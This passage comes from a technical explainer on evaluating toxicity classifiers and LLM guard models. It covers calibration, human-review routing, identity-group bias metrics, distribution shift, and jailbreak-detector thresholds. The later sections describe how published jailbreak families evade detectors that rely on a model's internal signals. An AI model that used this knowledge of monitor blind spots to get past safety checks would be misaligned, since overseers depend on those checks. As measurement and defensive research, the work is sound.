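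The score is the model's probability of writing a particular word, such as "safe", which training has only loosely tied to the chance that a message violates the policy. Liu and colleagues tested this with nearly empty inputs. Llama Guard gave a prompt consisting of a single space a 75.5 percent probability of being safe, and a prompt consisting of just the word "unsafe" 18.2 percent. They also asked Llama Guard 3 to judge blank responses, which can't harm anyone. On average, it gave these a 62.9 percent probability of being safe when the user's prompt was safe and 16.4 percent when it was unsafe, so the score for a response can partly reflect the prompt.

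### How well calibrated the models are

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found most of them overconfident. Several models assigned a confidence above 90 percent to most of their verdicts. Even the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4 percent on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4 percent on responses, for MD-Judge. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's verdicts were good but its probabilities were unreliable, with an F1 of 92.8 percent and an ECE of 34.9 percent.

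Temperature scaling helped much less here than it had for Guo and colleagues. Most of the datasets had no separate texts for fitting, so Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and used it for all the datasets. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5 to 9.4 percent on XSTest, but its average on the other six prompt sets only fell from 29.8 to 29.1 percent. MD-Judge's average ECE on responses got worse, rising to 14.5 percent.

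They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labeled texts. It divides the model's probabilities for a text by its probabilities for a blank input, to cancel any bias toward one answer. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for most of the models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1 percent.

Hu's Safety-Flag, from July 2026, compares guard models with general language models on the same texts. It takes about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Besides the datasets already described, these include Ethics, a set of moral judgments about everyday actions, and ToxiChat, a dialogue dataset unrelated to ToxicChat despite its name. The five general models in the ranking are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results say little about the best current models:

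| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 |

OLMo has the lowest ECE of the five models, meaning its confidence is closest to its accuracy. But its accuracy is only 68 percent, and it misses more than half of the harmful items. Someone who chose among the five by calibration alone would therefore choose the one that misses the most harmful content.

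Temperature scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, counting a sixth, larger model that Hu tested but didn't rank. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, with the same mix of benchmarks in both. The matching data probably explains much of why Hu's result was better than the one Liu and colleagues got, though the two studies also used different models. Temperature scaling didn't change any verdicts, and Llama still flagged 85 percent of the benign items.

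The four guard models flagged between 4 and 19 percent of benign items, compared with an average of 33 percent for the general models on the same six benchmarks (Hu left out Ethics). They were also better calibrated on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard's and Aegis's errors were more evenly split between false alarms and misses, though their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same name.

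The general models' error rates also depend on the prompt. Hu asked them to answer A for "flag" and B for "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false alarms on XSTest fell from 97 to 33 percent. On Ethics, the swap reduced the share of harmful items OLMo missed from 80 to 2 percent but raised its false alarms from 3 to 73 percent. So the 85 percent figure describes Llama with one prompt and a threshold of 0.5, and another prompt or threshold could give a very different balance of errors.

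Hu also works out which general model would do best at different prevalences and different weightings of misses against false alarms. At 1 percent prevalence, OLMo does best even when a miss counts as much as ten false alarms. In 1,000 messages, it would raise 97 false alarms and miss 5.4 of the ten harmful ones, for a total equivalent to 151 false alarms. But flagging nothing would be equivalent to only 100. Under these conditions, the threshold on scores from balanced data should be 0.91, but Hu's verdicts use 0.5. An operator would have to raise the threshold before any of these models was worth using to block messages automatically.

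### Sending uncertain cases to people

A gate can also pass a message to a human reviewer when the classifier is unsure. To measure the benefit, Hu ranked each model's verdicts by confidence, set aside the least confident half for review, and computed the error rate on the rest. Averaged over the six general models, the error rate fell from 26 to 15 percent. Setting aside a random half would have left it at 26 percent.

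The gain depended on whether the model was less confident when it was wrong. Gemma's error rate was 8.4 percent on the automated half, compared with 17.3 percent on all items. If the reviewers made no mistakes, 4.2 percent of all verdicts would be wrong, compared with 8.7 percent if items were chosen for review at random. OLMo's error rate fell only from 32.2 to 24.7 percent because it was confident about many of its errors, so reviewers never saw them.

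Temperature scaling can't make a model's confidence better at picking out errors, since it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence. Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For every general model, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probability but worse at picking out the errors, so the token probability is the better choice for a review queue.

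Reviewing half of the traffic would mean 500,000 messages a day on the million-message service, which is far too many. Comparing the cost of a review with the expected cost of each error gives a more realistic range. If a review costs r and reviewers are always right, the gate should allow a message when the expected cost of allowing it, p × c_FN, is less than r, and block it when the expected cost of blocking it, (1 − p) × c_FP, is less than r. It should send everything in between to a person. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss 10 and a review 0.2, the gate allows messages with a probability below 0.02, blocks those above 0.80 and sends the rest to reviewers.

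If the scores are calibrated for data that is half toxic, but only 1 percent of the traffic is toxic, that range runs from 0.67 to 0.9975. A message scored 0.5, the most uncertain kind in Hu's test, has a 1 percent chance of being toxic in this traffic, so the gate should let it through without review.

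## Errors on texts that mention identity groups

Early toxicity classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. If about 10 percent of the comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, Bayes' rule implies that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a classifier that used only that word would be right more often than wrong if it predicted "toxic". The same calculation for "black" gives about 11 percent, only slightly above the overall rate.

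Many later datasets have a similar weakness. Harmful posts make up no more than 3 percent of tweets, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), so dataset builders often search for hateful keywords or heated topics to find enough of them. This can create misleading links between ordinary words and the toxic label.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences built from templates, such as "I hate all [group]", with 51 identity terms. For each term, they measured how far its false-positive rate was from the overall rate. The sum of these differences fell by 29 percent, but it didn't fall when they added random Wikipedia passages instead.

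On ordinary comments, AUC was 0.960 before the change and 0.959 after it. Someone comparing the two classifiers by AUC alone would have had no reason to choose the improved one.

### How a good AUC hides the problem

Overall AUC hardly changes because texts about any one group are usually a small part of a benchmark. Suppose 2 percent of benign texts and 5 percent of toxic texts mention a certain group. The classifier has an AUC of 0.98 on the texts that mention the group and the same AUC on all other texts. But it gives every text that mentions the group a higher score, so the benign ones score as high on average as toxic texts that don't mention the group.

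Every toxic-benign pair then falls into one of four types. With normally distributed scores, the AUCs are:

| Benign text | Toxic text | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the group | Doesn't mention the group | 93.1% | 0.98 |
| Mentions the group | Mentions the group | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| Mentions the group | Doesn't mention the group | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| Doesn't mention the group | Mentions the group | 4.9% | 1.00 |

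The weighted average is 0.97, so the classifier looks excellent even though it ranks a harmless text about the group above a toxic text about something else half the time. Fixing the problem completely would raise the overall AUC only to 0.98.

### Three AUCs for each group

Borkan and colleagues proposed reporting the last three rows of this table separately for every group.

Subgroup AUC uses only texts that mention the group. A low value means the classifier can't separate abuse of the group from harmless discussion of it. In the example it is 0.98, because raising the scores of all these texts equally doesn't change their order.

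BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") AUC compares harmless texts that mention an identity group with toxic texts that don't. It detects errors such as rating "I am a gay man" as toxic. When it is low, the harmless texts often score higher than the toxic ones, and many thresholds will wrongly flag the harmless texts.

BNSP AUC makes the reverse comparison, between toxic texts that mention the group and harmless texts that don't. A low value means the toxic texts get scores so low that a gate would probably miss them.

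Borkan and colleagues applied these metrics to Perspective's first toxicity model and to a later one that Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless text. On template sentences, they found:

| Term | Subgroup AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, first model | BNSP AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
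| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The first model gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. The subgroup AUC of 0.98 does not reflect this error. The model also scored some abusive sentences containing "straight" too low, though this problem was milder.

The improvement was smaller on real comments. It appeared mainly in short ones, where the bias had been worst and Jigsaw had added most of the extra text. Jigsaw had added no text about Black or Asian people, and scores for comments about them didn't improve.

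All three metrics depend on correct labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew that its author probably wrote in African American English. A classifier that reproduced the labels of annotators who didn't know this could flag too much text in that dialect and still get a high subgroup AUC.

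### Pinned AUC and the 2019 competition

The Jigsaw researchers first tried to describe each group's treatment with a single number, pinned AUC, which is computed on a mix of texts about the group and an equally large sample of all texts. This worked on the template sentences because half of the sentences for every term were toxic. The proportions differ in the Civil Comments data, where 28 percent of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments.

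That difference changes pinned AUC even if the classifier stays the same. In the earlier example, pinned AUC is about 0.87 if 8 percent of the texts are toxic in both halves of the mixture, and about 0.94 if 28 percent of the texts about the group are toxic. It rises because the classifier ranks the additional toxic texts about the group very well, and these offset its errors on the harmless ones. Pinned AUC can therefore make bias look milder for the groups that attract the most abuse.

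*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) acknowledges that pinned AUC can hide bias when class proportions aren't carefully controlled. The paper replaces it with the three separate AUCs, which don't change with the share of toxic texts. AUPRC would have been a poor replacement because it favors groups with more toxic texts.

Jigsaw's 2019 competition combined the three AUCs with overall AUC. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a conference. *MAFIA* (2024) gives the formula:

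score = ¼ × overall AUC + ¼ × M(subgroup AUCs) + ¼ × M(BPSN AUCs) + ¼ × M(BNSP AUCs)

M is a power mean over the N groups:

M = ( (1/N) Σ mₛ⁻⁵ )^(−1/5)

Here mₛ is the AUC for group s. The negative power pulls the mean toward the lowest AUC. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and a ninth has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 but M is 0.83. The final score is about 0.03 lower than it would be if all nine groups had 0.95, which is a large difference in a competition.

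This gave entrants a good reason to improve performance on the worst-served group. But the final score doesn't show which group that is, or whether the classifier's errors there are false alarms or misses.

### The false-positive rate at a shared threshold

A gate usually applies the same threshold to every text. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that the classifier in the earlier example flags 1 percent of all benign texts. It will flag about 44 percent of the benign texts that mention the group and 0.1 percent of other benign texts. On the million-message service, benign messages that mention the group would account for roughly 8,800 of the 9,900 false alarms a day.

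The BPSN AUC of 0.50 is a clear sign of a problem here, but the operator can't infer from it that the rate is 44 percent. Group AUCs can also show no sign of the problem. Suppose harmless texts about a group score between 0.4 and 0.6, other harmless texts score below 0.3, and all toxic texts score above 0.7. Overall AUC and all three group AUCs are then 1. A threshold of 0.65 gives no false alarms, but a threshold of 0.5 blocks about half of the harmless texts about the group and no other harmless texts.

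Another measure from Borkan and colleagues, the negative average equality gap, detects such shifts. It is the chance that a harmless text about the group gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless text about something else, minus one half. For "bisexual", the later Perspective model had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 but a gap of 0.41, so a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than 91 percent of the other harmless sentences, on average. Like AUC, this measure doesn't depend on a threshold, and the researchers note that some thresholds may still produce more bias than others.

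An operator therefore needs each group's false-positive rate at the threshold in use, as well as its AUCs. Dixon and colleagues point out that automatically removing comments based on a biased score would make it harder to discuss topics where people naturally use the word "gay". If moderators instead reviewed the highest-scoring comments first and published them as they went, comments containing the word might appear sooner than others.

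### Testing one kind of sentence at a time

HateCheck's short test cases help explain why a group's false-positive rate is high. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, tested four classifiers, including Perspective's score for attacks on identity groups, with a threshold of 0.5. Perspective's results on some of the harmless cases were very uneven:

| Harmless case | Example | Classified correctly |
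|---|---|---|
| Profanity without hate | "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here." | 98.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]." | 84.1% |
| Praise for a group | "I love [group]." | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | A speaker uses a slur for their own group with pride or affection | 28.4% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% |
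| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 3.8% |

Perspective could evidently distinguish hateful from harmless swearing, but it often missed the words that turn a hateful phrase into a defense of the targeted group. It misclassified every reclaimed use of three of the five slurs tested.

The templates also allow a comparison between groups, because only the group's name changes. Perspective was right about 80 percent of the time for each of the seven groups, so this comparison would have shown almost no problem with it, even though it classified most condemnations of hate as hateful. Another classifier, trained on a Twitter dataset, was right on 35 percent of the cases about women and roughly 70 percent of the cases about each of the other groups.

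A high score on one of these tests shows only that the classifier lacks the weakness being tested. Röttger and colleagues recommend using the tests in addition to real-world data.

### Recent moderation systems and guard models

Some newer systems make similar mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that the services relied heavily on group names. They flagged too many harmless texts that contained words such as "Jews" or "Muslims", and missed coded hate that named no group. In Hu's examples, the general language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence in which someone disclosed something about themselves. In the same examples, OLMo-2-7B, also a general language model, let through an exclusionary statement that contained no slur.

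Sabadin and colleagues tested guard models on HateCheck and on *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which has similar tests in ten other languages. They measured how often each model flagged harmless cases that resemble hate, and how often it missed hateful statements without slurs or profanity. The AUC measures how well it ranked those hateful statements above the harmless cases:

| Model and language | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
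|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard, Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

The AUCs show that neither model could tell hateful from harmless Hindi much better than chance. Both models had their lowest false-positive rates on Hindi because they flagged less Hindi of any kind. Those rates alone would make it seem that the models treated Hindi speakers best, so either metric can be misleading without the other.

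The size of these errors is little evidence of how often the guard models would make them on ordinary chatbot traffic. The harmless cases were deliberately difficult, and developers built the guard models to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech.

Small samples can also create apparent gaps between groups. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10 percent. The best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per language, and 4.6 points with 400. They recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. A tester needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the others, and about 800 for a 5-point difference. These numbers apply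 separately to harmless and harmful cases.

Error rates can also differ widely between dialects of English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators and found that one blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than those in Standard American English.

A guard model that follows a written policy may still make such errors, even if the policy states that reclaimed slurs are allowed. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on three slurs, using labels from members of the communities concerned. None of the systems agreed reliably with those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. A clear policy makes such errors easier to find and correct, but *Policy Over Purpose* concludes that definitions alone can't supply the contextual judgment needed to tell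 pride from abuse.

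## When real traffic differs from the benchmark

A service's messages usually don't resemble a benchmark's texts, but an operator who copies a threshold from the benchmark assumes they do. Violations may be rarer on the service, its users may write about other topics, or its rules may be different. These differences don't all affect AUC, F1 and the gate's error rates in the same way.

### Three kinds of shift

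In the simplest case, only prevalence differs. Toxic messages make up a smaller share of real traffic than of the benchmark, but the toxic and benign messages are each the same kind as in the benchmark. The ROC curve and the false positive and false negative rates at any threshold stay the same, while precision and F1 fall.

A change in the kinds of text a classifier receives can change its ROC curve. For example, a classifier might have an AUC of 0.95 under the normal model, and a threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a recall of 50 percent. If benign messages on a new service score half a standard deviation higher, perhaps because people there argue about politics, the false-positive rate rises to 3.4 percent and AUC falls to 0.90. If toxic messages also score half a standard deviation higher, AUC stays at 0.95 and recall rises to 69 percent, but the false-positive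 rate is still 3.4 percent.

The third shift is a change in what counts as a violation. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 daily violations in the million-message example are insults, and the operator decides to permit insults. The gate stops the same messages as before, including 3,600 insults that are now false alarms. Precision falls from 48 to 29 percent and F1 from 0.62 to 0.43. If the insults score like the other violations, AUC falls by only about 0.002, because insults make up 0.4 percent of the messages now counted as benign.

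| What changes | AUC | F1 | Gate with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Stays the same | Falls as violations get rarer | Same error rates, different precision |
| Kinds of text | Can rise, fall or stay the same | Usually changes | Error rates can change a lot |
| Policy | Often changes little if few texts change label | Can change a lot | Stops the same messages, but different ones are errors |

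A new service often brings all three at once, so a bad result there can be hard to explain.

### A random day on Twitter

Building a dataset by keyword search changes both the prevalence of toxicity and the kinds of text in the dataset. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead sampled tweets at random from all those posted in the 24 hours starting on September 21, 2022. The sample has 240,000 tweets, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators with detailed guidelines labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

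Only 0.7 percent of the tweets were hateful on average. The researchers then tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity groups, several open classifiers and two small language models. Average precision was 87.2 percent on HateCheck, 40 percent on existing academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. Perspective's results for some of the samples were:

| Sample | Hateful tweets | Average precision, academic datasets | Average precision, random tweets |
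|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| German | 1.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| United States | 0.5% | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 31.6% | 9.1% |

Much of this drop may come from prevalence. Random scores would have an average precision of about 69 percent on HateCheck and 0.4 percent on the English tweets. In the normal model, a classifier with an AUC of 0.89 has an average precision of about 70 percent when 20 percent of texts are hateful, and about 10 percent when 0.4 percent are. So even a drop as large as the one in English doesn't prove that the classifier ranks real tweets worse.

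The researchers' estimates for human review give more information about how well the classifiers rank tweets. When the best classifier for each sample flagged 10 percent of tweets, it caught between 70 and 90 percent of the hate in most languages and countries. Because so few tweets are hateful, its false-positive rate was also about 10 percent. Under the normal model, those rates correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.90 to 0.96, which many papers would call good.

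The classifier still isn't good enough to remove tweets automatically. If moderators reviewed the highest-scoring 10 percent of tweets and caught 80 percent of the hateful ones, only about one in 18 reviewed tweets would be hateful at the average prevalence. They would have to read 5.1 million tweets a day for English alone. If they reviewed only the top 1 percent, they would catch 20 to 40 percent of the hateful tweets in most samples.

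For Turkish, though, the top 10 percent of tweets contained only 40 percent of the hate, so the ranking itself was poor.

The kinds of text also differed from those in academic datasets. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, and on average they made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. Many of the hateful tweets that classifiers missed were political. Political hate accounted for 66 percent of all hate in German but gets less attention in academic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers did better where the groups covered by those datasets matched the groups that people attacked, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labeled data had no significant correlation with performance. Both results are based on only 12 samples.

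Some of the errors depend on how hate is defined. If a platform banned all offensive language, many of those high-scoring offensive tweets would be correct flags. In Nigeria, an open classifier reached an average precision of 30.9 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for Perspective. The researchers suggest this may be because their guidelines drew partly on the definition used to train that classifier.

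The estimates for individual samples are uncertain. The Kenyan sample, for example, has only 31 hateful tweets. The data also cover a single day on one platform, and the classifiers date from 2024 or earlier. A better classifier would rank tweets more accurately, but hateful tweets would be just as rare.

### Comment classifiers on chatbot prompts

ToxicChat tested Perspective, a classifier for public comments, and other classifiers on messages to a chatbot. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught 2.7 percent of the prompts that Lin and colleagues had labeled toxic. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7 percent. Both were usually right when they flagged a prompt, with precision of 90.9 percent for Perspective and 84.3 percent for OpenAI. HateBERT, the classifier trained on Reddit posts, caught 77.3 percent, but its precision of 6.3 percent was no better than flagging prompts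 at random.

Perspective's recall was so low partly because of the threshold. To discard harmless prompts before labeling, the researchers used a cutoff of only about 0.04, which missed almost no toxic prompts in their trial. Judging by how many prompts they discarded, that cutoff would flag about a third of benign prompts. Perspective could therefore work as a rough first filter for chatbot prompts, but no threshold would make it suitable for blocking them.

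Lin and colleagues also trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| ConvAbuse, abuse aimed at conversational AI | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% |
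| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

Combining the older datasets didn't help, as ConvAbuse alone gave a better F1. It is also the one closest to ToxicChat in subject.

Part of the gap comes from the jailbreaks that ToxicChat counts as toxic. The version trained on Jigsaw comments caught 4.7 percent of them, compared with 83.5 percent for the version trained on ToxicChat. The F1 of 72.1 percent may overstate how well the classifier would do on another chatbot, because the training and test prompts came from the same demo in the same two weeks.

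### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

Testing on many datasets doesn't solve this problem if the classifier has trained on other texts from the same datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of harmful requests, other attacks on language models and ordinary text. Fomin trained probes on a language model's activations and tested them in two ways. The first test used random texts held out from every dataset, which is the usual method. For the second, Fomin trained the probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out.

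A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 under the usual evaluation method and 0.912 when tested on whole datasets left out of its training. Across four language models, this gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some datasets contain only attacks and others only benign text, so a probe can score well by learning to recognize the datasets. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6 percent of the time. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, however, because it was also large on datasets that contain both classes.

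The false-positive rate at a fixed threshold varied even more. With the threshold at 0.5 and each dataset left out of training in turn, the Llama probe's results on benign datasets were:

| Benign dataset left out | Texts flagged |
|---|---|
| Dolly, written instructions and questions | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| softAge | 4.9% |
| 10k_prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron, company emails | 17.4% |

An operator whose users paste in emails could therefore get over 40 times as many false alarms as a test on Dolly would suggest. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, and none came near to closing the gap.

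### Changes of language and region

Language shift can damage both the ranking and the threshold. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested toxicity classifiers in 17 languages. For six of them, they could compare the best classifier trained on data from the same source as the test with the best one trained on other data. They also translated the texts into English and used a classifier that supports English:

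| Language | AUC, trained on matching data | AUC, trained on other data | AUC, after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Translation did about as well as training on matching data in every language except Russian. In Ukrainian, where the researchers had no classifier trained on matching data, translation raised AUC from 0.64 to 0.85. These are the best results from many combinations, so an operator without labeled texts for choosing the best combination would probably do worse.

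For five Indian languages, the best AUC was below 0.5 both with and without translation, so benign texts tended to score higher than toxic ones. All five test sets come from the same dataset, so the cause may be its labels rather than the languages. Bell and colleagues warn that their datasets differ in subject and labeling rules, and that the results for individual languages are unreliable.

Guard models have similar gaps between languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests several on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts. WildGuard's F1 is 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model scores 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic in strict mode, but 74.8 and 43.5 in loose mode, which counts prompts labeled "controversial" as safe. The model evidently gives that label to more of the harmful Arabic prompts, so a cutoff that works tolerably in English misses far more in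 Arabic. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also finds that guard models score highest in English and calls those scores a "deceptive ceiling".

A classifier that supports a language can still fail on the way people in one place use it. Llama Guard 3 caught only 56.4 percent of the unsafe Taiwanese prompts that Chu and colleagues collected. About 69 percent of the unsafe prompts it missed were phrased as a gossip-style question common on Taiwanese forums, which looks harmless if read literally. Fine-tuning on local data raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.654 to 0.970, which means the model ranked the prompts better. Changing the threshold alone couldn't have produced that gain.

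Qwen3Guard's main problem on the same prompts was its policy on political content. In strict mode it wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion, but a service elsewhere might well block it.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

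*Beyond AUROC*, from November 2026, tests detectors of jailbreak prompts on four chat models. The four main detectors use a chat model's internal signals and were tested on 12 families of published jailbreaks. The researchers set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 5 percent on 200 curated prompts from Dolly, then applied it to benign prompts that real people had sent to chatbots.

Researchers set the threshold for a detector called MTK using 200 prompts from the Dolly dataset. Its false-positive rate on real prompts from ToxicChat was then between 11.6 and 27.2 percent, depending on the chat model. The small sample doesn't explain this result, because chance could have produced a rate of only up to about 9 percent. Equally small samples of real prompts gave a lower false-positive rate than Dolly did. Real prompts tended to score higher than Dolly prompts. MTK also uses some Dolly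 prompts as its examples of benign text, which may make other Dolly prompts look especially safe.

Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back down to 3.2 to 5.4 percent. But on Llama-2, its average recall over the 12 families fell from 96.5 to 57.0 percent. MTK had reached 96.5 percent only by flagging almost a quarter of the benign prompts from ToxicChat.

Recall was also very uneven. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks but a recall of only 0.2 percent, or about one prompt in 500. Under the normal model, recall at the same false-positive rate would be about 55 percent.

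### Why recall can jump from 11 to 100 percent

On Llama-2, MTK's AUC for this family was 0.942. It caught 11.4 percent of the prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4 percent, and all of them at 7.6 percent. The researchers measured the false-positive rates on 500 benign prompts, so the increase from 5.4 to 7.6 percent was only 11 more false alarms.

This can happen when all the prompts in a family have very similar scores. Recall is near 0 while the threshold is above the cluster and near 1 once it is below. AUC shows roughly the false-positive rate at which recall will jump. An AUC of 0.942 means that the false-positive rate averages 5.8 percent when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. With tightly clustered scores, recall has to jump near that rate, and here it jumped between 5.4 and 7.6 percent.

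The same calculation explains the result on Llama-3. An AUC of 0.918 means that, on average, 8.2 percent of benign prompts score higher than a prompt in the family. The threshold allowed a false-positive rate of only 3.2 percent, so almost every prompt in the family scored below it.

The original prompts in this family all made the same underlying request, which could explain why their scores were so similar. The researchers therefore built a new set of the same type with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2 percent on Llama-2 and 0.7 percent on Llama-3, so the lack of variety wasn't the main reason for the misses.

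If a threshold is close to such a cluster, a slightly different sample of benign prompts could move the threshold to the other side, and measured recall for the family would change from near 0% to near 100%.

With a limit of 1 percent, every detector that used internal signals had poor recall. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUC over the 12 families, 0.962, but its average recall was only 17.4 percent. A simple linear probe on the same chat model had the highest average recall, 41.6 percent, with a lower AUC of 0.938.

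These were published jailbreaks whose authors hadn't tried to evade the detectors. An attacker who adapts to the gate could do better.

### What a new threshold can repair

*Beyond AUROC* separates failures of ranking from failures at the operating point. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUC of 0.090 on Llama-3 for the jailbreak family that MTK missed, so it usually scored those jailbreaks below benign prompts, which no threshold can fix. MTK ranked the family above most benign prompts, so a lower threshold would catch it.

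However, lowering the threshold would raise the false-positive rate from 5.4 to 7.6 percent, adding about 22,000 false alarms a day on the million-message service. If the operator can accept a false-positive rate of only 1 percent, even MTK's failure is a ranking failure in practice, because too many benign prompts score higher than the jailbreaks.

Recalibration is most useful for controlling false alarms, and the operator can do much of it without labels. If a gate flags a share q of all traffic and the prevalence is π, then

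FPR ≤ q / (1 − π)

because the false alarms can't outnumber the flags. At 1 percent prevalence, a threshold that flags 1 percent of recent traffic has a false-positive rate of at most 1.01 percent on that traffic.

Checking recall is harder because it requires labeled violations. At the average prevalence in the Twitter sample, someone would have to label about 14,000 random messages to find 100 violations.

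When the ranking is at fault, the classifier needs new training data or new reference examples, but these can fix one weakness and create another. *Beyond AUROC* added examples resembling the missed family to MTK's reference prompts and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, recall for that family rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average recall for the other 11 families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, another chat model, the same change lowered recall for the family from 43.8 to 32.4 percent and average recall for the others from 47.2 to 9.5 percent. An operator who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to test the old attacks again.

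A new threshold can also help after a policy change if the new policy is just stricter or looser than the old one. Treating controversial texts as safe raises the F1 of the largest Qwen3Guard model from 68.8 to 81.3 on OpenAI's moderation set, which has relatively permissive labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that some benchmarks allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the chatbot will answer safely, while others count any risky prompt as unsafe so that it can be stopped at the start.

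But if the operator permits insults and bans medical advice, moving the threshold can't make both changes. A guard model that reads a written policy could in principle make both, but it may not follow the policy reliably. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) finds that existing image guardrails often recognize risky content but don't adjust their decisions when the rules change.

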